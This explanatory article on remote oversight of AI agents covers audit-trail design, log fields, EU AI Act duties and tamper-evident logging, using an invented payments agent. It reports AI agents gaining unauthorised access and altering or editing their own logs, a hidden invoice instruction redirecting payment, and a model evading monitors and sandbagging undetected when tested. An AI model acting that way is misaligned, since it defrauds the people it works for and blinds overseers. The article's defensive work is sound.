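# Remote human oversight of AI systems: complete data and audit trails

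## What remote oversight depends on

In remote oversight, people supervise a system from a distance and depend on transmitted or stored data. Operators of oil pipelines, power grids and water systems have worked this way for decades. Firms that hand payments, software changes or plant settings to AI systems are in much the same position.

Engineers call the older arrangement supervisory control. A computer runs the process from moment to moment, while a person receives information from the computer and occasionally gives it new instructions. The process may run on its own while the person checks it from time to time and makes changes if needed, or the computer may carry out one instruction, report back and wait for the next. In both cases the computer makes fast corrections at the machine, so a slow connection delays the person's instructions without making the machine unstable. However,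 the person knows the process mainly through what the computer reports.

Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that companies install automation because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator cannot follow the computer's steps in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, quotes her conclusion: "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." That may be too bleak as a general rule, but it is a fair warning that access to data may not be enough for effective oversight.

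### A payments agent and its records

Suppose a manufacturer in Leeds uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and two employees in Bristol oversee it. An agent here means an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by calling software tools. This one opens an invoice, looks up the purchase order and calls the bank's payment service.

The model at the agent's core depends on the software around it, called the harness, to run the agent and pass its tool calls to the bank and the invoice system. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI developer Anthropic, explains that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. The harness also matters for oversight because it usually writes the log.

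A log is a time-ordered record of events that a machine writes as they happen, such as "invoice opened at 10:02" and "payment of £8,400 requested at 10:03". A transcript is the stored text of one run of the agent, including its actions and, if the firm keeps it, its written reasoning. An audit trail is a broader set of linked records from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what, when and on whose authority. For a single payment, it would need at least the invoice, a manager's approval, the log entry and the bank's own record, linked by a shared reference number or something similar.

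None of these is the same as what happened in the world. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's transcript ends by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The Leeds agent might end a run with "payment sent" after the bank has rejected the transfer, and staff in Bristol who read only the transcript would think the supplier had been paid.

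Two more terms, integrity and completeness, describe how good a record is. If the bank sent 41 payments on a Tuesday and the log has 40 entries, the log has integrity as long as no one has changed the entries the harness wrote, but it lacks completeness because one payment is missing. A digital signature would authenticate the 40 entries but wouldn't reveal the missing payment. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) insists on distinguishing integrity from completeness because people often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails.

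### Stopping, reviewing, proving

The Bristol staff may have three different jobs to do with these records, and data that suit one job can be useless for another.

The overseers in Bristol need little data to stop a bad payment, but they need it before the money leaves. The payee, the amount and a flag that the supplier's bank details changed last week may be enough. The EDPS regards oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. The firm partly controls how long the overseers have to do so. If the bank settles within seconds, they won't have time to stop a payment, but the firm can give them an hour to check any payment above £5,000 by holding it.

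When a reviewer checks last month's payments, it hardly matters if the data arrive a day late, but the data must show which invoice the agent read, what it sent to the bank and what came back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this principle auditability, meaning that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions throughout a run and after it. Zhao distinguishes between the configuration a firm declares before a run, the steps recorded so far during the run, and the record of the finished run. The configuration can show a reviewer that the agent was able to pay any account in the country, but only a run record can establish which accounts it paid.

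Proof is harder still, since an auditor or a court has no reason to take the firm's word. Suppose the firm claims that a person approves every payment. By Zhao's account, nobody can check this until the claim specifies the version of the policy, the payments and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes each of them, and a decision rule fixed before anyone reaches a verdict. If the only record of an approval is an entry by the agent's own software, the outsider still has to trust the firm. Even an unaltered record may not be enough. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) distinguishes integrity from answerability, which is roughly whether the record contains the information needed to answer the question. An unaltered log of the amount and time of every payment will not settle who approved what if no entry links a payment to an approval.

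Remote oversight needs both a way to block bad actions live and a reliable record of what happened. *Auditable Agents* (2026), which sets out what makes an agent's actions auditable, considers the objection that all the effort should go into live blocking, and replies that even a human override needs a record of where it came from. It also warns that a dashboard of prompts and tool names can leave out approvals, the caller's identity and any guarantee against later edits. Records alone are not enough either, because even a perfect signed archive that reaches Bristol overnight arrives too late to stop the actions it records. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act also treats logging and human oversight as separate duties.

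### The four steps of an intervention

Someone in Bristol can stop a payment in Leeds only if something records the event, the data reach Bristol, a person or monitoring software notices the problem, and the response comes in time. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* describes oversight as a loop of sensing, decision and intervention. For remote oversight, it helps to divide sensing into recording the event and delivering the data, because an entry that stays on a server in Leeds is useless for stopping the payment.

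The probability that a harmful event gets stopped is then a product:

P(stopped) = P(captured) × P(arrives | captured) × P(noticed | captured and arrived) × P(response in time | captured, arrived and noticed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor after the first covers only the harmful events that every earlier step handled successfully. If every factor is 0.95, as an illustration, the product is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Out of 1,000 harmful payments, the log misses 50, the connection loses about 48 of the rest, the staff overlook 45, and the response comes too late for 43 more. Roughly 185 payments therefore go through, even though each step works 95% of the time. To stop 95% overall, each step would have to succeed about 98.7% of the time. A single weak step also limits the whole system. If the factor for noticing is 0.5 and the other three are 0.99, the product is below 0.49.

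Better data mostly help the first three factors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change what happens, knowledge of the risk and how to avert it, enough self-control to act, and the intention to do so. Data feeds supply part of the knowledge but none of the other conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly separates monitoring from the means to intervene, which it makes a distinct requirement. It treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a person searches for signs of trouble among many meaningless cues.

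Overseers can have the knowledge and power to intervene and still lack the right intentions. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax data with welfare claims and issued debt notices wherever the two differed. Its staff could in theory override a notice. The EDPS attributes their failure to do so to internal policies and targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

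### Seventeen hours at Marshall

Pipeline companies use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, explains in *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2005) that these systems collect sensor readings in real time and display them to controllers at a remote site, who can operate valves and pumps from there. This is a clear case of remote oversight, and one accident shows where the four steps can fail.

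At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, an Enbridge oil pipeline burst in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan. The controllers were in Edmonton, Alberta, 2,500 km away according to Maclean's (*It took controllers in Edmonton 17 hours to turn off the flow*). The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) reports that three alarms appeared on the operator's display almost at once. Within about five minutes he also had a severe leak alarm, which indicated a large imbalance in the volume of oil in the line. The monitoring system had therefore captured signs of the rupture and delivered them to the operator.

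But the operator was just finishing a planned shutdown, which can also produce erratic pressures. An analyst attributed the leak alarm to column separation, a vapour bubble in a pipe that oil does not completely fill. The alarm then cleared, as these alarms do once the flow stops. The next shift lead told investigators that nobody had mentioned the alarm to him, and the company did not require a written record of what one shift told the next. During the night and morning, the control room started the line twice and pumped for about an hour and a half in total, releasing 81% of the roughly 843,000 gallons that escaped.

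People in Marshall had better information. At 9:25 p.m., about three and a half hours after the rupture, a resident called the emergency number to report a very strong smell of natural gas or perhaps crude oil. Anyone there could also have seen that the land is fairly flat. This weakens the vapour-bubble explanation, because such bubbles usually form where a pipe changes height.

Having people on site was not enough, though. Firefighters who drove out could not find the source, and the call had gone to the county's dispatchers, not to the control centre in Edmonton. At 11:17 the next morning, more than 17 hours after the rupture, a gas utility worker told the control centre that there was oil on the ground. By then a supervisor had approved a third start. Staff began closing valves less than five minutes after the worker's report.

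The response was quick once it began, and nearly all the delay was in noticing the leak. Marshall was not unusual. The NTSB's 2005 study of 13 pipeline accidents found that controllers were late to recognise the leak in 10 of them. The AI incidents of 2026 also varied in how long the news took to arrive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* mentions a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which monitoring picked up unusual outgoing data and staff contained the incident within an hour. It also mentions an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal on 18 June. Services Australia, a government agency, received notice twelve weeks later, on 10 September.

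A person on site can smell, hear and feel things that no sensor measures, and can walk over and look. Similarly, the accounts clerk in Leeds may know that the warehouse never received the goods, or that the supplier's finance director did not sound like himself on the phone. But nobody can observe the agent's own actions this directly. A manager sitting beside the server cannot see or hear the harness call the bank, and depends on records as much as the staff in Bristol do.

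### When the missing events are the harmful ones

Repeated chances to stop a harmful event add less protection when the misses are not independent. Three independent chances, each with a 0.81 probability of success, would leave less than 1% of harmful events unstopped. The Edmonton staff had repeated alarms but interpreted them all using the same explanation, so their misses were not independent and the extra alarms helped far less than that calculation suggests.

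A worse problem is that people use the wrong rate for the capture step. The formula needs the capture rate for harmful events, but a firm will naturally measure the rate over all events, because ordinary events are plentiful. Multiplying the probabilities is still valid, since it follows from the definition of conditional probability.

Suppose the Leeds agent makes 10,000 payments, of which 100 are harmful, and the log records 9,500. The firm measures a capture rate of 95% regardless of which payments are missing. If the gaps are random, the log misses about five harmful payments, and the figure for the whole chain remains 0.81. If 60 of the 500 missing payments are harmful, the capture rate for harmful payments is 0.40, and the figure for the whole chain falls to 0.40 × 0.95³, or about 0.34. If all 100 harmful payments are missing, both figures are zero.

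Harm and gaps in the log might occur together for ordinary reasons. An agent that departs from its usual procedure may use a tool that nobody connected to the log. A fault can disable the logging system along with the system it monitors. And a person or machine that wants to hide a payment has a reason to tamper with its log entry.

The staff in Bristol cannot settle the matter by reading the log more carefully. Zhao gives a short proof of this for emails, which also applies to payments. In one possible history of a month, the agent makes payments *a* and *b*, both with valid approval. In another, it also makes payment *c*, which no one approved, and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict on both histories, yet the claim that every payment had approval is true only in the first. The only verdict that cannot be wrong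 is "undecidable". Signing the log does not help, because *c* was never in it. The first factor in the product therefore stays unknown for the harmful payments until someone compares the log with a record that the agent and its operators do not write, such as the bank's.

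## What has to be recorded

Comparing the agent's log with the bank's only helps if both contain enough detail to match entries for the same payment, and "payment sent, Tuesday" isn't enough. The firm also has to choose what to record before the agent starts work, because it can't later add anything the harness didn't log. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the ways firms fall short of the EU's AI Act, traces logging faults mainly to decisions that firms make before deployment.

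### What the agent read and did

Inputs are whatever the agent read before it acted, such as the clerk's instruction, the invoice and the supplier's entry in the database. Suppose the agent paid £8,400 into a fraudster's account. Without a record of the inputs, nobody can tell whether it misread a genuine invoice or correctly read a forged one, and the firm would respond differently to each. A link to the invoice may not be enough, since someone could have replaced the file. The log needs a copy or at least a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file does. A hash can show that the invoice has changed since the agent read it, but it can't recover the original.

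A tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, which are the values the agent fills in. For a payment, these include the amount, the account number and the reference. If the log gives only the name, a reviewer can see that the agent made a payment, but not to whom or for how much. A summary such as "Paid Hartley's March invoice" is not much better, because it describes the task but omits the account number, which might belong to someone else. The harness should therefore record each call exactly as it sent it.

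The log also needs to include the bank's reply to each request. The bank's service might accept the request, reject it, or send nothing back because the connection dropped. An agent that gets no reply may try again, and a reviewer who finds two requests and no replies can't tell whether the supplier received £8,400, £16,800 or nothing. An accepted request isn't yet a completed payment, so the request's effect needs its own entry, taken from the bank statement.

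### Who acted, and under what authority

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) divides the parties to a tool call into five layers: the human user, the firm that runs the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool itself. For example, a clerk might ask the main agent to clear the week's invoices, and the main agent might hand each one to a sub-agent. If all the agents use the same bank login, the bank's log lists them under one name, and nobody can tell which agent made a payment or for which clerk.

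Shared logins of this kind may be common. IAMDevBox, a commercial site about identity software, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting agents to tools. The analysis found that 53% of the servers relied on static keys. A static key is in effect a password for software, and it doesn't identify which of the programs holding a copy is using it. The analysis covers published code, so the share among systems that firms run could differ.

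A reviewer also has to know which version of the system made the payment. If the firm says it fixed a fault in May, nobody can check whether a bad payment on 12 May came from the old version or the new one unless the log records the version. Zhao would have each run record identify the model, its tool definitions, and controls such as the approval gate. Settings can matter just as much. If someone in Leeds raised the threshold for holding payments from £5,000 to £50,000 on a Friday, that would explain why a £20,000 payment wasn't held, even though the model had not changed. Version numbers won't always let a reviewer repeat the run, because a model can give different answers to the same input and its developer may have withdrawn it.

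Permissions change as well. Suppose the finance director allows the agent to pay up to £10,000 per invoice and withdraws the permission at 3 p.m. on 14 June. A £9,000 payment would be legitimate at noon that day but not at 4 p.m. A log entry that reads "permitted" records the result of a check but not the information needed to repeat it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* points out that the validity of delegated authority depends on its scope, any later withdrawal, and the moment of use. The log has to record all of these as they stood at the time, because the current list of permissions doesn't show what was allowed in June.

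Each approval record needs the approver's name, the time, the decision, and what was on the approver's screen. Without the screen contents, if a supplier's bank details had changed, nobody could tell whether the approver overlooked the change or never saw it. The log should also include overrides and refusals. A manager who has approved 2,000 payments in a row may have been right every time, but someone should probably check, and a log of approvals alone can't distinguish that manager from one who also refused payments. Proving that an approval covered the payment that was eventually sent requires more than the agent's log.

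The records should also show whether anyone could have stopped the payment. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, an ordinary action log isn't enough to establish this, because it depends on who had the authority to step in and how much time they had. An hour's hold doesn't help if the only person who could cancel the payment was on a flight. The firm therefore needs to record the duty rota and when the hold started and ended, along with the payment itself.

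### Putting the entries in order

Timestamps show the order of events if the clocks agree. In a teaching example that Zhao constructed, an authorisation server logs a person's approval of an email at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway logs its delivery four seconds later, at 10:02:15. If the server's clock had run five seconds fast, it would have logged the approval at 10:02:16, and the email would seem to have been approved after it was delivered. A clock error could equally hide a real breach. Systems usually avoid such errors by regularly setting their clocks from a common source, and it helps if the log records when they last did so.

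Timestamps alone aren't enough to match entries across systems. If the Leeds agent pays the same supplier £8,400 twice in one afternoon for two different invoices, the bank's records show two similar payments, and nobody can tell which approval belongs to which payment. The audit trail's shared reference number solves this if every system copies it into its own entry. Zhao's example includes an email whose log entry has no such number and names no approval. A storage migration has also destroyed the server's log for that hour. The verdict on that email is "undecidable", however many other entries survive. Under a separate draft on audit architecture at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), each participant would keep its own records and pass the shared context along with every request.

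Some questions can only be answered if the log links different actions. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* describes two agents in one organisation. Agent A is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and agent B is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. There could still be a breach if something A read ended up in a message from B, and a list of permitted actions can't show whether it did. The log would have to connect the document to the message, and mark the document as confidential and the message as going to traders. Even then, the connection can be lost if an agent rewrites the material in a summary or a person transfers it from one screen to another.

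### Two lists of fields

Engineers have begun to write such requirements down. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way for agents to prove their identity and obtain permissions using existing internet standards. An IETF working group has adopted the proposal, now called AIMS. It is still a draft, and its requirements bind only software that claims to follow it. The July text (IETF, 2026) sets seven minimum audit fields, several of which combine two items. The companion to the Singapore Consensus on managing risks from agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a list that starts from the agent's work rather than its permissions.

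| Item | AIMS draft, minimum fields | Singapore Consensus, logging guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Absent | Included |
| Tool calls | Tool and action, without arguments | Tool and arguments |
| Outputs and effects | Only the decision to allow or refuse | Outputs and outcomes |
| Agent and user | Both | Under a separate principle on identity |
| Versions of model and settings | Absent | Absent |
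| Permissions in force | The decision, the risk state behind it, and withdrawals | Absent |
| Approvals and overrides | Only as permission decisions | Under a separate principle on human oversight |
| Time | Included | Absent |
| Linking identifier | Included | A general duty to keep trails coherent across agents |
| Written reasoning | Absent | Included |

The two lists complement each other fairly well, and a firm that adopted only one would have large gaps. The Leeds log could meet the AIMS minimum by recording that the agent requested a payment at 10:03, that the server allowed it, and the reference, without the amount or the payee. Zhao found the same gap in the later working-group version. The gap would be easy to close, since the IETF text already describes short-lived permissions that apply to one transaction and can contain its amount. The Singapore list would capture the amount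 and payee but not whether the agent still had permission to pay. Neither list includes the model version, so a firm would have to add it.

### The agent's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Bengio and colleagues want developers to log it, including the plans an agent rejected and the influence of documents it retrieved. The chain of thought can contain information that tool calls don't. Suppose a forged invoice contains a line in white type telling any AI reader to use a new account number. The log of actions shows that the agent opened the invoice and paid the new account, but it would look the same if the supplier had really changed banks. If the agent wrote "the invoice instructs me to use the updated account", the reviewer has a good idea of where to look. Monitoring software may even detect the sentence before the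 payment goes out.

However, a model produces this text in the same way as any other output, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the payment. The model may leave out something that affected its choice, or give a justification that had no effect on it. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic research suggesting that reasoning traces are not always faithful to the model's underlying reasoning. A firm that rents a model may also receive only a summary of the reasoning, which it should label as a summary in the log.

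OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) gives more reason for caution. It reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means roughly that an observer is less able to detect misbehaviour from what the model writes. The model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

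These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. They show that Astra can hide things when told to, not that it does so in ordinary work. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and found no evidence of secret messages inside innocent-looking text. Still, the company had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the problem, and it concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

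Models' reasoning may become harder to read. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation before the model writes anything. Safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read the reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. This is still a forecast about other companies' choices, but a firm that builds its oversight around readable reasoning is relying on it not coming true.

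It makes sense to keep a model's reasoning and investigate anything alarming in it, but not to accept clean reasoning as proof that a payment was proper. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 10,000 payments are harmful, and that a monitor reading the reasoning flags 90 of them along with 1% of the 9,900 ordinary payments. Nearly half of the 189 flagged payments are harmful, and 10 harmful payments remain among the 9,811 that pass. If a newer model's reasoning reveals less, the monitor might flag only 50 of the harmful payments and the same number of ordinary ones. About a third of the 149 flagged payments would be harmful, so flags would still be well worth investigating, but 50 harmful payments would now pass, five times as many as before.

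### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act has the best-known legal duties on logging, but they cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A system that ranks job applicants in Lyon would normally be covered. The Leeds agent probably isn't, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These must include events relevant to identifying risks, to the provider's monitoring of the product after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation. The deployer is the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database, the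 input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Driouich and colleagues treat a longer list of fields, including an operator ID and risk flags, as mandatory for high-risk systems in general. The list is sensible, but it goes further than the text of Article 12.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* argues that a log with little detail causes the most trouble here. A list of events may satisfy part of Article 12 without helping to show that anyone could have intervened. The paper does not claim that the Act requires any particular format, which seems right.

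Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months is short for some purposes. If a firm kept its logs only for the minimum period, an auditor who arrived in January to examine the previous year would find none from before July. UK companies generally have to keep accounting records for six years for tax purposes, so if Leeds adopted the six-month figure, it would keep the invoice for more than five years after deleting the record of why the agent paid it.

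The EU's 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, also postponed the high-risk duties. As Zhao notes, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. Some commercial pages, such as IAMDevBox's, still give the old date of 2 August 2026, which was correct when that page appeared in the spring.

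Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. A finished standard gives firms a legal presumption of compliance only after the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. According to Zhao's September 2026 survey of guidance, standards bodies were still drafting their guidance on logging. None of the documents Zhao could read specified which records would settle a particular claim. A buyer who wants to know whether a person approved every payment will therefore have to write the necessary fields into the contract.

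### The case for recording less

These records add up to a large store of sensitive text, and there are good reasons not to keep one. Cost is probably the weakest of them for a firm like the one in Leeds. If the complete record of a run takes up a megabyte and the agent makes 10,000 payments a month, six months of records take up 60 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. A company with 10 million runs a day would accumulate about 1,800 terabytes in the same period. At an assumed two US cents per gigabyte per month, storing that much would cost about $36,000 a month, and making it searchable could cost more. But most of that volume is documents and reasoning. If the core fields (who, what, how much, when, with whose permission) take a kilobyte per run, they need a thousandth of the space, so cost is not a good reason to leave them out.

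Privacy is a stronger objection. Invoices contain names, addresses and bank details, and the agent's reasoning may repeat any of them. Data-protection law in both the EU and the UK limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, with no general exemption for logs. Logs are also an attractive target for attackers. Bengio and colleagues describe guidance from Google that treats logs as an attack surface, because they can hold users' inputs and sensitive arguments, and calls for protecting them separately. An access token works like a temporary key, and a thief who finds one in a log may be able to use it, so the IETF text recommends logging an identifier or a hash instead.

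Recording only selected fields partly meets these objections. The firm can log a hash of the invoice and leave the document in the accounts system, where the law requires a copy anyway. Hashing protects short values less well. A UK account number has eight digits, so an ordinary computer can hash all 100 million possibilities and find the match in about a minute. Mixing a key into the hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* also predicts that a larger log brings diminishing returns if it lacks the categories and links needed to answer questions. The paper describes a planned test of the underlying theory, in which three panels of experts would receive different versions of the same records, but it reports no results. The prediction is plausible, because ten more gigabytes of logged reasoning would not show which of two identical payments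 a manager approved if nothing linked the approval to the payment.

The firm can keep evidence while restricting who sees it. Staff in Bristol could work from a short ledger of payments and approvals. The full transcripts would stay locked until two people agreed to open one, and each opening would be recorded. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar ledger in OpenAI's guidance on agents, which lets users check what an agent did without approving each step. Restricting access limits casual browsing and makes misuse easier to trace. It does less to protect against a break-in, because the data still exist, so the firm also needs to encrypt them and set a date for deleting them.

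Sampling saves the most space but loses the most evidence. Suppose the firm keeps full transcripts for a random 10% of payments. If the same fault affects 20 payments, the chance of having at least one of their transcripts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, which is good enough for finding a recurring fault. But if a supplier asks about one particular payment, the chance of having its transcript is only 10%. Driouich and colleagues class logging by sample alone as a compliance gap under the AI Act. A reasonable compromise is to keep the core fields for every payment, keep everything for payments that are large, go to a new account, or trigger an alarm, and sample the bulky material for the rest. The selection should run outside the agent, which could otherwise influence which of its own transcripts are kept.

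## Detecting changes to a stored record

Even if the Leeds firm keeps all the right fields, someone could edit them before a reviewer reads them. Suppose a supplier disputes a payment in December, and the log entry from June shows £4,800 where the supplier remembers £8,400. An edit to an ordinary text file leaves no mark in the text, so the entry can't settle the dispute. This is a practical problem, since the AI incidents of July 2026 included altered transcripts.

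An employee, an intruder or the agent itself might change a stored record. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four widely used open-source agents that run on a user's own machine. They report that three of the agents lack system logging and the fourth has only part of it. All four also controlled access to files at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text. With that design, an agent that has a command line may be able to change its own log.

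Cryptography doesn't prevent such an edit. It leaves evidence for anyone who checks, and if nobody checks, it achieves nothing.

### A chain of hashes

The hashes that fingerprint an invoice can also help protect the log. SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, produces 32-byte hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. The harness could store a hash beside each log entry, but anyone able to change the entry could also compute a new hash and overwrite the old one. Separate hashes also wouldn't reveal that someone had deleted an entry along with its hash.

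A hash chain links the entries by making each hash cover the previous hash as well as the new entry:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The table shows a chain of four entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. Someone has changed the amount in entry 2 from £8,400 to £4,800.

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
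|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice 2207 opened | 3fa9 | 3fa9 |
| 2 | Payment of £8,400 requested | c07e | 1e8b |
| 3 | Bank accepted the request | 51d2 | a770 |
| 4 | Run ended | 9b64 | 04cd |

If the editor left the stored hashes alone, a checker who recomputes them from the start gets 3fa9 for entry 1, which matches the log, but 1e8b for entry 2, where the log has c07e. The fault is therefore at entry 2. If the editor also replaced entry 2's hash, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose stored hash, 51d2, was computed from c07e. Deleting or swapping entries breaks the chain in the same way.

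But the editor can also replace the hashes of entries 3 and 4. The log then contains 3fa9, 1e8b, a770 and 04cd, and it passes every internal check. An ordinary computer can hash more than a million short entries a second, so someone who controls the whole log could rebuild a year of payments almost at once. They could also start at entry 1 and invent the entire history.

### Checkpoints and signatures

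Suppose instead that the harness had sent the last hash, 9b64, to the firm's auditor in York before anyone made the edit. When the firm later produces a log that ends in 04cd, the auditor knows that the log has changed. To hide the edit, the firm would need altered entries that still hash to 9b64, which nobody knows how to find. The hash held in York is a checkpoint, and the harness should send it with the number of entries it covers. Otherwise the firm could drop entry 4 and present the first three as an older state of the log.

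A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. If the harness sends one at 6 p.m. each day, the firm has eight hours to rewrite a 10 a.m. entry without detection. A failed match also doesn't identify the altered entry. The auditor can narrow the change down to a day by finding the last checkpoint that still matches, but recovering the original text requires a copy of the log.

A digital signature shows where a checkpoint came from. The harness signs the checkpoint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Without a signature, the firm could claim that the auditor made up 9b64. The copy in York is still necessary, because the firm holds the private key and can sign 04cd just as easily. If the auditor has one signed checkpoint and the firm later produces a different one for the same four entries, the two signatures prove that someone signed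 two conflicting histories with the firm's key.

The firm might also keep two logs from the start and show one to the auditor and the other to the bank. Each log would be a valid chain, and each recipient's checkpoints would match the version it had seen. The auditor and the bank could detect this only by comparing checkpoints. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed for this kind of untrusted logger. In this scheme, whoever submits an entry immediately passes the resulting checkpoint to auditors, or the logger publishes its checkpoints where every auditor sees the same ones.

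Append-only storage, which some disks and cloud services offer, accepts new data but prevents existing data from being overwritten. This stops an intruder or an agent that has no control over the storage settings from changing the record. It restrains the firm less, because the firm could write a false log to a new disk, so an outsider still needs a checkpoint.

Storage that doesn't allow deletion also conflicts with the duty to delete personal data. If the log holds only hashes of the invoices, the firm can encrypt the invoices and later destroy the key, which makes them unreadable without breaking the chain. If the storage does allow deletion, the firm can use a method from Crosby and Wallach to remove entries under an agreed rule and prove that it removed nothing else. In one test, they purged 98% of a log of four million entries.

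### Protecting what came before a break-in

If an intruder takes over the harness at 3 p.m. and the last checkpoint went out the previous evening, most of a day's entries are exposed. Forward integrity protects those entries without contact with an outside party. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described the idea in 1997 and later applied it to access logs that have to survive break-ins (Bellare and Yee, 2001).

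The harness starts with a secret key, k₀, and a verifier elsewhere keeps a copy. For each entry, the harness computes a tag, which is a kind of hash that nobody can produce without the key. It then derives a new key and deletes the old one:

tagᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, entryᵢ), then kᵢ₊₁ = F(kᵢ)

MAC stands for message authentication code, the keyed hash. F is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An intruder who breaks in when the current key is k₂₀₀ can forge entry 200 and everything after it. But k₁₂₀ no longer exists on the machine, so the intruder can't make a valid tag for an altered entry 120. The verifier, who can recompute every key from k₀, will detect the change.

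The intruder could still cut the log off at entry 119, as though the machine had stopped there. If the harness had to write an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, the missing entries would be suspicious. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and also prevents the intruder from reading the earlier entries, which matters if they contain bank details.

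Forward integrity suits an honest firm that might suffer a break-in, or whose agent might get control of its own harness. It doesn't protect an auditor against the firm. The firm could keep a copy of k₀, and nobody outside can check that it deleted the old keys. Because k₀ is enough to produce every tag, the verifier could forge entries too, so the tags wouldn't settle a dispute between the firm and the verifier.

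### Short proofs from a tree

An auditor with a checkpoint may want to confirm one payment in a log of a million entries. With a hash chain, the firm has to supply that payment and every later entry up to the checkpoint, about half a million entries on average. This is slow, and it exposes other suppliers' payments to an auditor who asked about only one.

A Merkle tree avoids both problems. For four entries, the harness hashes each one to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then hashes them in pairs to get H(a,b) and H(c,d), and hashes those two together to get the root, which serves as the checkpoint. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the firm sends the entry along with *a* and H(c,d). The auditor hashes the entry to get *b*, hashes *a* and *b* together, hashes the result with H(c,d), and compares the final hash with the root. If anyone has changed entry 2, the two won't match.

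This is an inclusion proof. It takes two hashes for a log of four entries and three for eight, and each further doubling adds one more. A proof for a log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries therefore needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. On a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach measured proofs that averaged about 3 kilobytes, a size partly due to the labels they carried for searching. A hash chain would have needed about 800 megabytes.

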